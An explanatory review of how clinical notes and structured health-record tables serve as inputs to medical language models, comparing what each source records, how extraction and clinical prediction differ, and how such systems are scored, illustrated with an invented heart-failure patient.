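# Clinical notes and tabular records as inputs to medical language models

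## What a patient record contains and how a model reads it

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or general practice keeps on a patient's illnesses, tests and treatment. The structured record, also called tabular data, holds diagnosis codes, laboratory values, vital signs and prescriptions in fixed fields. The clinical text, or notes, includes the admission notes, progress notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries that clinicians write in prose. Most research on health records has used only the structured record, since statistical programs need numbers in columns. Language models learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. This training lets them answer questions about a passage, so researchers can now use the notes at scale.

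A common estimate is that 80% of the data in patient records is unstructured. *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* traces that estimate to business data, so the figure is poor evidence about hospitals.

### One patient, recorded twice

Ellen Marsh, an invented patient aged 71, comes to an emergency department on 3 March short of breath, spends six nights in hospital and goes home on 9 March. Her structured record looks like this:

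| Date and time | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2019 | Diagnosis code | E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications |
| 8 January | Prescription | Furosemide 40 mg tablet, once daily, active |
| 3 March, 13:20 | Heart rate | 104 per minute |
| 3 March, 13:20 | Oxygen saturation | 91% |
| 3 March, 13:45 | Creatinine | 1.6 mg/dL |
| 3 March, 13:45 | Potassium | 5.3 mmol/L |
| 3 March, 14:30 | Order | Furosemide 40 mg, intravenous |
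| 11 March | Billing code | I50.9, heart failure, unspecified |

The admitting doctor types this note at 15:10 on the first day:

> 71F, 5 days worsening SOB, sleeping in chair. Ran out of water tablets 2 wks ago, not collected since husband died in Jan. T2DM. Ex-smoker, stopped 2010. No chest pain, no fever. Legs swollen to knees. Imp: likely heart failure, ?chest infection less likely. Daughter worried pt not coping alone. Plan: IV diuretic, echo, social work r/v.

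(SOB is shortness of breath, T2DM is type 2 diabetes, and "imp" introduces the doctor's impression.)

Diabetes and the intravenous diuretic appear in both the note and the table. The potassium and creatinine results, the pulse, the oxygen level and the exact dose appear only in the table. The smoking history, the absence of chest pain, the bereavement and the daughter's worry appear only in the note. Heart failure appears in the table eight days after the doctor wrote it in the note, and by then the doubt about a chest infection is gone.

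The prescription row is misleading. It lists furosemide, the "water tablet" in the note, as active because a prescriber ordered it and nobody has cancelled it, but Mrs. Marsh has not taken one for two weeks. The table alone suggests that her heart failed despite treatment. The note shows that her treatment lapsed, for a reason that will still exist when she goes home.

Codes in real records can also leave out a doctor's uncertainty. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) pairs codes from British general practice with the prose a doctor might write for the same item. In one example, the code is "referral to psychogeriatrician", but the note amounts to "review in four weeks, refer?", which suggests the doctor is still deciding whether to refer the patient.

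### Why clinicians code some things and write out others

The structured fields and the free-text notes in a patient record come from different sources. Monitors and laboratory systems supply many of the numbers, clinicians enter orders and some of the diagnoses, and in many hospitals specialist coders assign the billing codes after the patient has left. In *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, Ford, Carroll and colleagues (2016) collected the reasons clinicians give for using codes or prose. Codes are easy to search and retrieve, support billing, and let a practice prove that it met its targets. Prose is quicker to enter, is a better reminder of the encounter, and has room for a vague diagnosis, a strange collection of symptoms or a line of reasoning. A clinician weighing several possible diagnoses may code only the one that justifies the treatment.

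Ford and colleagues describe general practices where many doctors pick one "summary" code for a consultation and type the complications underneath. A new diagnosis from a hospital clinic may arrive as a letter, which the practice files under a code meaning only "letter from specialist". *Optimising the use of electronic health records*, a study of rheumatoid arthritis in primary care, adds that doctors may choose the code the software offers most readily, even if it is inappropriate, and put the clinical detail in the text. *There Are Too Many, but Never Enough*, a case study of how clinicians code depression, reports that the codes served managers and researchers but contributed little to decisions about the patient.

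Clinicians accept structured entry for some tasks. Golburean, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text*, observed and interviewed 14 physicians in a Norwegian surgical department that had recently changed its record system. The physicians liked structured forms for ordering operations because the system copied the entries into the postoperative report. They preferred prose for most other purposes, and they distrusted the problem list (the coded summary of a patient's current conditions) because they knew colleagues often didn't fill it in. One said that when the list is empty, "the patient looks healthy on paper, but there are many illnesses".

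Counts from a London hospital suggest that it is reasonable to distrust the coded parts of a patient record. McErlean, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, found that over 85% of the clinicians they surveyed rated structured recording of problems, medications and allergies as important, but only 18 of 39 always or usually used problem lists in outpatient clinics. Among inpatients, only 113 of 1,263 billing diagnoses (about 9%) had a matching entry on the problem list before the hospital introduced a tool to help with coding. A missing code is therefore weak evidence that a condition is absent, and a model trained on codes learns clinicians' recording habits as well as patients' illnesses.

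Notes have problems of their own, because much of their text can be copied or inserted by software. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, cite a count of 23,630 hospital progress notes in which the author had typed only 18% of the text. Another 46% was copied, and the remaining 36% came from templates. Two physicians who reviewed random passages of notes for the 2026 paper judged 37% to 42% of the characters to be laboratory values, vital signs and similar data that the software had imported, so a good part of a note can repeat what is already in the tabular record.

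### From record to model

The standard method for tabular prediction is gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits (is creatinine above 1.5? has the patient had more than two admissions this year?) that ends in a small adjustment to a risk score, up or down. Training starts from one score for everybody, measures how far each patient's actual outcome lies from the prediction, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of its output to the score, and repeats. After M rounds, a patient with columns x has the score

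F(x) = F₀ + η·h₁(x) + η·h₂(x) + … + η·h_M(x),

where each h is one tree and η is the fraction. A logistic function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

The choice of columns determines what information a tabular model receives. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) used MIMIC-IV, one of a public family of de-identified hospital datasets from a single Boston medical center. For the trees, they made one column for each of roughly 15,000 distinct codes and filled it with the number of times that code had occurred. Mrs. Marsh would have a 1 for creatinine, a 1 for potassium and zeros nearly everywhere else. The value 1.6 and the order of events are lost. Other designs keep the latest value of each test. When a language model beats trees that had only counts, some of its advantage may come from test values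 the trees were not given.

A note does not have to be arranged in columns. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that the model's layers then revise based on the other tokens. In zero-shot use, a user asks the model a question using only instructions, without training it on examples of the task. The model can also condense the whole note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second model, such as gradient-boosted trees, can use those numbers as its columns. Researchers can also train the language model further on records of patients whose outcomes they know.

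Length is the practical obstacle. Cahoon and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, whose records averaged about 436 notes and 1.57 million characters. For their embeddings, they kept only the most recent 32,000 tokens. A larger input limit does not fully solve the problem, because models use long records less well. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynecology, accuracy fell steadily as the patient history grew longer, and the models' written rationales drew on less of the relevant evidence. Missed evidence may explain the fall in accuracy, but this explanation is less certain than the fall itself because another language model judged the rationales.

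A language model can also read the structured record once software has rewritten it as text. Gupta and colleagues replaced each code with its official description, added any numerical value, and stated the time since the previous event. The middle of Mrs. Marsh's table would read roughly "creatinine 1.6, potassium 5.3, 45 minutes, furosemide 40 mg intravenous". In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues listed labelled values ("Heart Rate: 92 bpm") and placed the clinical note after them, so that one model received both as a single text. Descriptions take up space, and *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (2026) compares them with two shorter formats: the bare codes, and a codebook at the top of the prompt that gives each distinct code a brief label.

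*Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025), however, argues that numbers lose context and detail when they are converted to words and then to a model's internal vectors, and that each kind of data should keep its native form. For example, Gupta and colleagues rounded values to one decimal place, which turns a troponin of 0.04 into 0.0 (troponin is a marker of heart damage that some laboratories report in hundredths). Still, deleting the numbers made predictions worse on all four of the team's tasks. Replacing the descriptions with meaningless identifiers also made predictions worse, so the model was using the meaning of the words. Removing the elapsed times made little difference.

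### Extraction and clinical prediction

"Using AI on medical records" can mean either extraction or clinical prediction, and people often cite studies of one as evidence for the other. Extraction turns a statement in clinical text into a value in a defined field. From Mrs. Marsh's note, a correct extraction is "smoker: former". Clinical prediction uses what is known at a stated time to estimate the probability of a future event, such as her return to hospital within 30 days.

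That stated moment is the prediction time, and a model may use only information recorded by then. For a readmission forecast made at Mrs. Marsh's discharge, the prediction time is 9 March, so the model cannot use the billing code of 11 March, even though that code is in the same table as everything else.

Scoring either job requires a reference standard, the answer that the researchers take as correct. For her smoking status, it might be the answer two nurses agreed on after reading the whole chart. For readmission, it is whether she came back by 8 April. Researchers usually rely on trained human reviewers for extraction, but McErlean and colleagues measured problem lists against billing codes, which have their own flaws. If the reference standard is wrong, a system's correct answer is marked as an error.

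*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) uses language models for both prediction and extraction. In its example, a synthetic patient with severe pneumonia still has low oxygen despite treatment 48 hours after admission, and the question is whether the patient will need a breathing tube before leaving hospital. One model predicts the probability from the notes up to hour 48. Another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the outcome from the later notes by determining whether anyone documented the tube. Its answer is the reference standard for the first model, so a misreading of the later notes would look like a bad forecast.

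### Scoring the two jobs

Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital and 100 return within 30 days. A model flags 150 patients, and 60 of those return.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system finds. Here it is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true, which here is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Computer scientists call these recall and precision, and often report their harmonic mean as the F1 score. Ford and colleagues point out in their 2016 review that PPV depends on how common the condition is. If a system finds 90% of true cases and correctly clears 90% of everyone else, half of its flags are right when one patient in ten has the condition, but only about 8% are right when one in a hundred has it.

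Sensitivity and PPV require a cut-off above which the model flags a patient, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If we pair patients who returned with patients who stayed home, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 gives the higher risk to the patient who returned in 80% of pairs.

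A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the rates at which events occur. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 in 100 return. Gupta and colleagues checked this in the usual way, by sorting patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and plotting each group's average prediction against its observed rate. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

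A model can rank patients perfectly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk now appears to have a 20% risk. Turtel and colleagues' results show a milder case. Before training, their model ranked patients moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.70. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.199, barely better than the 0.200 from a rule that gave every question the same 24.8% probability. Training on known outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.80 and lowered the Brier score to 0.145.

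### Why good extraction does not establish good prediction

Careful reading of the chart is enough to answer an extraction question, but a prediction question is about something that has not happened yet. A model could extract every fact about Mrs. Marsh correctly, including the uncollected tablets, and still be unable to estimate how much each one raises her chance of returning, because that estimate has to come from what happened to other patients.

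Cahoon and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Pro for both extraction and prediction in the same group of liver-transplant patients. For extraction, the model looked for 13 conditions, such as hepatitis C and ascites, that clinicians had identified by chart review. For prediction, it forecast five-year survival from the notes up to the day of the transplant. The positive outcome (evidently death, given how rare it was) occurred in 19% of patients. The model had a sensitivity of 94% and a PPV of 22%, which imply that it flagged about four in five patients. Flagging every patient would have given a PPV of 19%. Cahoon and colleagues describe the model's performance as strong on both tasks, but that is hard to defend for survival prediction.

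The test was not entirely fair to the model, though. The prompt included an instruction not to infer the outcome from "weak, ambiguous, or unrelated evidence". That instruction is sensible for extraction, but a five-year forecast has to rely almost entirely on weak evidence. The model also had to give a choice rather than a probability, so a poorly placed cut-off may account for some of the flags.

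Gupta and colleagues' results support the same conclusion with a different design. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, structured records in plain language and asked it to predict death and readmission zero-shot. Its AUROC across four tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.63, not far above chance. A model of the same family, trained on patient histories and outcomes, reached 0.78 to 0.93 from the same kind of text. Larger models need less of this training. GPT-5 reached 0.80 on Turtel and colleagues' questions with instructions alone. This evidence comes from a prediction test, and an extraction score could not have provided it.

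Research on notes and tables therefore comes in several designs, and each can answer a different question.

| Kind of study | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison of notes and tables | Which facts would a model miss if it had only one of the two? |
| Check of extraction against human reviewers | How often does the extracted value match what a trained person finds in the chart? |
| Arithmetic of extraction error | How far does a wrong value move a patient's estimated risk? |
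| Prediction test on past records | How well would the model have ranked and calibrated risk for patients whose outcomes are known? |
| Audit or stress test | Does a prediction depend on leakage (information unavailable at the prediction time) or on accidents of wording? |
| Experiment that combines inputs | Do notes improve a model that already has the table? |
| Observation of a system in use | What changes for clinicians and patients once the output reaches a ward? |

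## Comparisons of what notes and tables record

Mrs. Marsh's bereavement appears only in her note, and her potassium level appears only in her table. To find out how common it is for facts to appear in only one source, researchers list the items in many patients' notes and check which ones also appear in the structured record. The result depends heavily on how a program matches phrases in the notes to codes with the same meaning.

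### A count in Dutch general practice

*Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compares the codes and notes of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners, using data from January 2021 to January 2024.

1. A program called MedSpacy searched the notes for terms from a large medical thesaurus. It found 635 million mentions of symptoms, diseases, drugs, tests and other clinical concepts. The structured record held 132 million events.
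2. Language rules marked the mentions that a doctor had negated ("no fever"), placed in the past or attributed to somebody else, such as a relative. The team left these out, and 502 million mentions remained.
3. The team grouped the data by single visit and, separately, by whole patient record. The whole record also includes laboratory results and hospital letters that arrive between visits.
4. An embedding model turned the description of each concept into 768 numbers. Software compared every coded concept with every text concept in the same group and kept the best match for each.
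5. The team judged 1,764 pairs by hand as similar or not, and used those judgements to choose the score above which a pair counts as a match.

Embeddings were necessary because the two halves of a record use different vocabularies. A doctor may pick the code "Fracture: hand/foot bone" for an injury that appears in the text as a closed fracture of the hand, and an exact comparison would treat these as two separate facts. For two embeddings a and b, the score is the cosine similarity,

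cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

To set the threshold, the team used Gini impurity to find the score that best separated similar pairs from the others. If a share p of the pairs in a group are similar, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the pairs are all similar or all dissimilar. The best thresholds in four samples lay between 0.55 and 0.65, and the team chose 0.65, the strictest. A lower threshold would have produced more matches in both directions.

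| Share with a match in the other half | Whole record | Single visit |
|---|---|---|
| All coded concepts | 42% | 25% |
| All text concepts | 13% | 7% |
| Coded conditions | 75% | 55% |
| Conditions in the text | 36% | 22% |

The 13% match rate suggests that 87% of what doctors write never reaches the codes, and 58% of the coded concepts had no match in the text, so the notes cannot replace the table. The 42% that did match overstates how much of the table's information is in the notes, because the team described each coded measurement with its value and unit, whereas a text concept was only a thesaurus term. A match for creatinine therefore means that the note mentions creatinine, but the note may not give the result.

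The balance also depends on the reason for the visit. The median diabetes visit had 6 coded events and 12 text concepts, while the median depression visit had 1 and 15. In depression visits, 40% of the coded concepts appeared in the text, but only 5% of the text concepts had a coded match. In diabetes visits, the text repeated a smaller share of the codes, but the codes covered a larger share of the text. This is probably because a diabetes check produces weights, blood pressures and blood sugar results, which all have fields in the record, while a conversation about depression produces a diagnosis code and a written account. A model that reads only tables would therefore miss much more of a depression visit than of a diabetes visit.

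### What an unmatched concept can be

A count of unmatched text concepts can include new information, history already in the record, irrelevant words and extraction errors. In Mrs. Marsh's note, the swollen legs are new information, since no field in the table records them. Her diabetes was coded in 2019, so a comparison by visit would count it as unmatched although the record has held it for years. A thesaurus large enough to cover medicine may also contain "chair" and "daughter", which would count as concepts without a code. If the language rules failed to recognize "less likely" as an expression of doubt, the program would also count as unmatched a chest infection that the doctor had nearly ruled out.

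In the Dutch whole-record comparison, fewer than one in ten of the unmatched text concepts were conditions (about 42 million of 435 million), so the 87% of concepts without a match does not mean that 87% of illness is missing from the tables. The other unmatched concepts were observations, measurements, drugs, procedures and other items. Some of these surely matter, and hospital letters in particular contain findings that a general practice never codes.

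MedSpacy extracts concepts by looking up terms and applying rules, so it can miss a fact in unexpected words ("pt not coping alone") and can pick up a term used in another sense. Seinen and colleagues acknowledge that both errors would distort their results. A language model might find more of the unusual phrasings and fewer false concepts, so the 13% could rise or fall. The study also dropped negated mentions such as "no chest pain", which are useful to doctors and are recorded in notes but seldom in tables.

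### The claim that 80% of health data is unstructured

The same counts help test the still widely used claim that 80% of health data is unstructured. *Using AI to make medical records more accurate*, from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data research, gives an estimate that only 20% of the information in health systems is structured.

The business figure behind the 80% claim is also poorly supported. Wikipedia's *Unstructured data* attributes it to a 1998 rule of thumb from the bank Merrill Lynch, which put unstructured data at 80% to 90% of usable business information without any quantitative research. A writer for the trade site CMSWire looked for the origin and found only a mention of a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, but no copy of it. TDWI, a training organization for data managers, had already called the claim a myth in *Unstructured Data* (2007).

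The claim also rarely comes with a unit. Fortune (2017) reported a talk in which the biostatistician John Quackenbush said that the average hospital produces about 665 terabytes of data a year, four-fifths of it images, video and doctors' notes. These figures measure storage, and a single CT scan can take up more space than all the notes a patient ever accumulates, so readers can learn almost nothing about prose from them.

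If each coded event and each concept found in the text counts as one item, 83% of the items in the Dutch totals come from the text. This is weak confirmation because the count includes repeated mentions and all of MedSpacy's mistakes. The share also varies with the patients, from 54% in diabetes visits to 71% in visits for a COVID-19 vaccination and 92% in depression visits. No single percentage can therefore describe health records in general, and none of these figures measures how much of the useful information is in the text.

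### Events with no field and events that nobody entered

A fact can be missing from a table because the table has no field for it or because nobody entered it in the existing field. A hospital can fix the first problem by adding a field, but the second is a matter of habits and workload.

Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, separated the two causes in a German stroke registry of 18,069 patients at 30 centers who had treatment to reopen a blocked artery in the brain. Staff report complications during treatment, after 24 hours, at discharge and after 90 days. Each time, they fill in fixed categories for common complications and can describe anything else in a text box. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sorted the 9,146 informative text entries into 89 labels, which the team compared with the fixed categories. The team counted one kind of complication in one patient at one of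 the four times as one instance. Deaths were a separate category.

| Where the registry held the complication | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no matching field exists | 7,546 | 46.1% |
| Text only, a field exists but did not record it | 1,345 | 8.2% |
| Structured fields only | 6,736 | 41.2% |
| Both | 732 | 4.5% |

Of the 16,359 instances, 54.3% were recorded only in text, but in 85% of those cases staff had nowhere else to record them. The main example is pneumonia, the second most common complication, which affected 2,094 patients and had no field on the form. Adding a tick box for pneumonia would capture most future cases without a language model.

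For the eight kinds of complication that had a comparable field, the fields held 6,867 instances and the text added 1,345, an increase of about 20%. Some of these additions may not be true omissions from the fields, because the labels were broader than diagnoses. For example, a raised troponin counted as a heart attack. The text alone held far fewer instances than the fields, 2,077 of the combined 8,212, or about a quarter.

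The overlap is low, at 4.5%, in large part because the form's text box is meant for events that the categories do not cover. In an admission note, by contrast, a doctor describes the main problem whether or not a code for it exists. In the Dutch records, three-quarters of coded conditions also appeared in the text. The registry result is therefore better evidence about registries than about hospital notes.

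The text and structured data agreed more often on deaths than on complications. Of 1,088 mentions of death in the text, 96.3% coincided with a structured score of death at the same time point. Agreement is high when an event is unmistakable and the form includes it for every patient.

Some complications probably appear in neither the notes nor the tables. Patients without a documented complication were more likely to lack a 90-day outcome score (25%, against 13% of those with one documented), which suggests that staff documented some of these patients less thoroughly overall.

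### The same risk score from two sources

Counting mismatches does not show whether the missing facts matter. One way to test this is to calculate the same risk score from each source and compare how closely each version tracks an outcome that neither source defines.

In *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, Daskivich and colleagues (2018) compared coded problem lists with clinical notes for 1,596 men diagnosed with prostate cancer at two veterans' medical centers in California between 1998 and 2004. They calculated the Charlson Comorbidity Index from the problem list and again from a manual reading of the notes. The index gives points for serious illnesses such as diabetes and heart failure, with more points for the deadlier ones.

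The problem list contained 46% of the diabetes cases that the reviewers found in the notes, 23% of the heart failure cases and 8% of the heart attacks. False entries were uncommon. Specificity, the share of people without a condition whom a source correctly leaves out, was above 94% for every condition. The average score was 1.1 from the notes and 0.5 from the list. The team then compared the scores with deaths from causes other than prostate cancer over ten years.

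| Charlson score | Ten-year mortality, score from notes | Ten-year mortality, score from problem list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 58% |

Mortality rises with the score from the notes but has no clear relation to the score from the problem list. This may be because the men who scored zero on the problem list (first row) included both healthy men and men whose illnesses nobody had entered.

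The mortality figures are better evidence than the sensitivities, because the notes were the reference standard for the sensitivities, while a death does not depend on either source. One physician read most of the notes, and a second reviewer who checked a random 5% of the patients agreed on the score in 77.5% of cases. The lists are two decades old. Both scores could include diagnoses from the year after the cancer diagnosis, so the table does not show how well either would have predicted death if calculated on the day of that diagnosis. A program reading the notes in place of a physician would add its own extraction errors.

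Billing codes do somewhat better than this problem list, but they have similar gaps. For *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023), trained physicians reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. Among patients with severe sepsis (an infection that has caused organs to fail), Charlson comorbidity scores from codes had a correlation of 0.59 with those from charts. Only 34% of patients with severe sepsis had a code for it, and the share ranged from 11% to 59% across hospitals. Coded patients were also sicker, and 42% of them died in hospital, compared with 28% of all patients with severe sepsis. A researcher who used the codes to find cases would underestimate how common severe sepsis is and overestimate its death rate.

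The notes were incomplete too, since clinicians had named sepsis in only half of the charts of patients with severe sepsis. The reviewers identified the other patients by checking for an infection and failing organs. The sepsis code was present for 62% of patients whose charts named sepsis and 8% of those whose charts did not. Coders work from what clinicians write, so a program that searches the notes for the word "sepsis" would miss many of the same patients that the codes miss. To find them, it would need to combine signs of infection with evidence of organ failure, much of which is in laboratory values.

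Schwarzkopf and colleagues also compared the hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. When they identified sepsis cases by chart review and took only the risk factors from codes, the adjusted rates correlated at 0.91 with rates based entirely on charts. When they also used codes to identify the cases, the correlation fell to 0.09. Ten hospitals are too few for precise correlations, but the difference is very large. Mistakes in coding patients' other illnesses partly average out within a hospital, whereas uneven coding of sepsis changes which patients are compared.

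Rhee, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Risk Adjustment Using Clinical vs Administrative Data*, ranked 200 US hospitals by sepsis deaths using two sets of inputs. Of the 50 hospitals in the worst quarter under a model with codes for severity, 21 moved to a better quarter when the team replaced most of those codes with clinical data. The AUROC was about 0.77 for the model with codes and about 0.83 for the model with clinical data. The clinical data were laboratory results, drugs that raise blood pressure and ventilator use, all of them structured. The study therefore provides no evidence about notes, but it shows that results can differ between kinds of tabular data.

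In an earlier comparison led by Rhee, billing codes had a median sensitivity of 39% for thrombocytopenia (a low platelet count), according to Healio's *Sepsis surveillance limited by variations in claims data* (2018). A model with access to laboratory values can identify thrombocytopenia from the platelet count itself, without a note or a code.

### Falls, incontinence and the reason for a visit

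Diagnosis codes are weakest for problems that clinicians notice but do not treat as diagnoses. In *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025) trained a Finnish language model to find falls, incontinence, loneliness and limited mobility in 10.6 million text entries from 102,525 patients, who were between 50 and 80 when their records began. The model found a first fall for 31,987 patients, compared with 4,090 in the diagnosis codes. For incontinence, the numbers were 7,059 and 3,873.

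The model identified more patients from the text than had codes, but it missed some of the patients who did have one. It found about nine in ten of the patients coded for falls but only 31% of those coded for incontinence. For the remaining 69%, the model may have missed mentions of incontinence in some patients' notes, and other patients' notes may never have used the expected words. A hospital that replaced its incontinence codes with extraction from text would gain thousands of patients but lose more than 2,600.

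The two sources also seem to describe different people. After adjustment for age and sex, patients with incontinence recorded in the text died at about twice the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 1.99), while those with an incontinence code died at a lower rate than others (0.65). Women made up 79% of the coded group and 57% of the text group, so a plausible explanation is that the codes mostly captured fairly healthy women who had sought treatment, while the text captured frail patients whose nurses described their daily care. For falls, the hazard ratio was 1.31 from the text and 1.04 from the codes.

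Lin and colleagues had no diagnosis codes for loneliness or limited mobility to compare with the notes. Patients who needed help to move about had a hazard ratio for death of 2.19, but loneliness had no association with death (0.97). A fact that appears only in notes may therefore be a strong sign of risk or no sign of it. These results do not show whether such facts improve a prediction that already uses the table.

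Emergency departments offer a closer comparison, because some record the reason for a visit both as free text and as a menu choice. Mehra, Wekhof and Keller (2024), in *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records*, studied 52,222 visits to a Zurich hospital. A physician typed a short suspected diagnosis, and staff chose one chief complaint from a drop-down list. The researchers sorted the menu items into 12 symptom groups and built keyword lists to sort the text into the same groups. The two versions agreed poorly, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.6.

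After the researchers accounted for the menu choice, eight of the 12 text groups were still associated with hospital admission and nine with the triage urgency score. The text therefore added information, but perhaps not only because it was prose. Physicians often wrote it before the patient arrived, based on what an ambulance crew or another doctor had told them, so the two entries could come from different people at different times. The menu also allowed only one complaint, while the text could mention several. A menu that allowed three might have captured some of the added information. Another limitation is that the keyword lists left a fifth of the texts without a group.

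### What each half tends to hold

MIMIC, the Boston hospital dataset, also has missing fields. KnowLab's *Why bother using free-text clinical notes for research or patient care?* (2021) points out that MIMIC's notes list the drugs patients were taking when they arrived, but the structured tables in the version it describes do not. A model given only those tables would have data on the drugs patients received in intensive care but none on what they took at home.

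The table below groups the main kinds of fact by whether clinical notes or tabular records usually capture them better. The evidence is uneven, and some rows are based only on a reason to expect a difference.

| Kind of fact | Better source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, especially several at once | Notes | Weak agreement between text and menu in Mehra and colleagues |
| Falls and limits on daily life | Notes | Nearly eight times as many patients with falls in the text in Lin and colleagues |
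| Social circumstances | Notes | No code for loneliness in the same Finnish study |
| Complications outside a form's categories | Notes | Pneumonia and delirium in Asperger and colleagues |
| Drugs taken before admission | Notes | KnowLab on MIMIC |
| Reasons for a decision | Notes | Clinicians' own accounts of why they write prose; no count |
| Complications with their own field | Table | 94% of recurrent strokes only in structured fields in the German registry |
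| Exact laboratory values | Table | Better ranking of risk in Rhee and colleagues |
| Doses and times of orders | Table | The ordering system stores them; no count |
| Trends over hours or months | Table | Frequent, dated measurements; no count |

Notes and tables both record severity. The phrase "sleeping in chair" in a note shows a doctor how badly heart failure affects Mrs. Marsh at night, and an oxygen saturation of 91% in a table shows how well her lungs were working at 13:20.

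Tables can capture times and trends that notes omit because of how the data are collected. In the Dutch practices, whole records contained about three times as many structured events as the visits alone, because much of the data, such as laboratory results, arrives outside consultations. In intensive care, a monitor can store a timestamped reading every few minutes, but the doctor who reviews the readings in the morning may write only "stable overnight", which is not enough to reconstruct the trend.

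## Checks of extraction against human chart review

The counts from Dutch general practice came from a program that looks up terms and applies rules. Such a program finds words well, but the word "stroke" in a note may refer to a current, past, or suspected stroke, or to a parent's stroke. Language models can use the rest of the note to tell these apart. Researchers measure how often they succeed by comparing the values a model extracts with those that trained people find in the same charts.

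### Why context matters

A keyword rule records a condition whenever its name appears. The table shows what such a rule would make of five ordinary sentences.

| What context settles | Sentence | Keyword rule | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "Pt seen by PT, walked 20 m." | Prothrombin time (PT, a clotting test): done | A physical therapist saw the patient |
| Negation | "Denies chest pain." | Chest pain: yes | Chest pain: no |
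| Time | "History of stroke, 2011." | Stroke: yes | An old stroke, not the reason for this admission |
| Person | "Mother had breast cancer at 50." | Breast cancer: yes | Family history only |
| Uncertainty | "Admit to rule out pneumonia." | Pneumonia: yes | Suspected, not confirmed |

Programmers can add rules for these cases, but each exception needs another rule. For example, a rule that treats any symptom after "denies" or "denied" as absent handles the second sentence but fails on "Denied chest pain until this morning", which means the patient now has chest pain.

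A language model doesn't need a rule for "until", because its layers revise the numbers representing each word in light of other words. In models that write text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama, these numbers can reflect only the word itself and the words before it. In "denied pain until this morning", the numbers for "pain" therefore reflect "denied" but not "until this morning". The numbers for "morning" can reflect the whole sentence, and the model uses the numbers for all the words when it writes its answer. The model learned from its training text how such words change a statement. In the same way, "seen by" and "walked" indicate that "PT" means a therapist, while "14.2 seconds" indicates that it means the clotting test.

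The ability to extract data from clinical notes varies between models. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and Zhang, 2026) compared expert human extractors with three models small enough to run inside a hospital, using 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis and a form with 185 fields. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, reached a mean accuracy of 86%. It was better than the humans at formatting dates and splitting up measurements, but worse at handling negation and clinical terms. Rewriting the prompts helped only slightly.

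### An extraction pipeline, step by step

A hospital that wants a model to fill in a smoking field for patients like Mrs. Marsh has to make several decisions first. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) is a useful guide to those decisions because it includes its full prompts. The work concerns interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that inflame or scar the lungs.

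1. **Define the field and its allowed values.** For smoking, these could be "never", "former", "current" and "not stated", with a ruling on awkward cases such as vaping. Chen and colleagues began with one-sentence questions, which worked poorly. Their final prompt for "does the patient have interstitial lung disease?" lists the diagnoses, scan findings, biopsy results and drugs that count as a yes, and the situations that count as a no.
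2. **Select the notes.** The Stanford team used only each patient's latest clinic note. That is cheap, but it can miss a fact that a doctor wrote down once, years ago. If the value will feed a forecast, the selection must stop at the prediction time.
3. **Write and refine the prompt.** Chen and colleagues corrected their wording on notes from 10 patients until every answer was right, then tested it on 100 others. Testing on the original 10 would have guaranteed a perfect score.
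4. **Require a quoted passage.** For Mrs. Marsh, the model should return "former" together with "Ex-smoker, stopped 2010". Software can then search the note for that passage, a check that Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, ran on their models' quotations. The search catches invented passages, but a genuine passage may still fail to support the value.
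5. **Allow "not stated".** Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, used notes on 2,000 Dutch patients with chest infections. The doctors recorded fever as present in 25% and absent in 33%, and did not mention it in the other 42%. A yes-or-no field would merge the patients without fever with the patients nobody described.
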